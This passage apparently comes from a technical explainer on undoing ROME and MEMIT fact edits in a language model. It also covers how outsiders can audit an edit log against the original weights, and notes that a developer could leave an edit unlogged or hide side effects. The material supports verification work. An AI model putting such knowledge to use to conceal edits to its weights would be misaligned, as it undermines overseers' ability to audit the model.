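Subtraction works less well when an edit depends on earlier ones. If ROME edits the model to place the Space Needle in Paris and later in Rome, the second logged change starts from the value for Paris. Subtracting only the first change leaves an output that matches neither the value for Seattle nor the value for Rome. For edits to different subjects, the error is usually only a little crosstalk. It is safer to restore the original weights and rerun the edits that should stay, which also works for a MEMIT batch.

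With an accurate log, the developer can count the edits, name every fact and remove any one of them, however many there are. An outsider has to trust that the log is complete and accurate, but if the original weights are public, they can check that the logged matrices add up to the actual weight difference. A match is weak evidence on its own, because many different lists of edits have the same sum. The outsider can also compute each named subject's key and check that it matches the logged input direction, which would expose most invented entries.

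But even a matching key does not prove that the log describes the edit fully. An entry could list only a change to the Space Needle's location, while the edit's residual also changes the name of the architect. To check for this, the outsider would have to test other prompts about the Space Needle or rerun the logged request and compare the results. Without the original weights, they could not even check the sum, and a developer could leave an edit out of the log.
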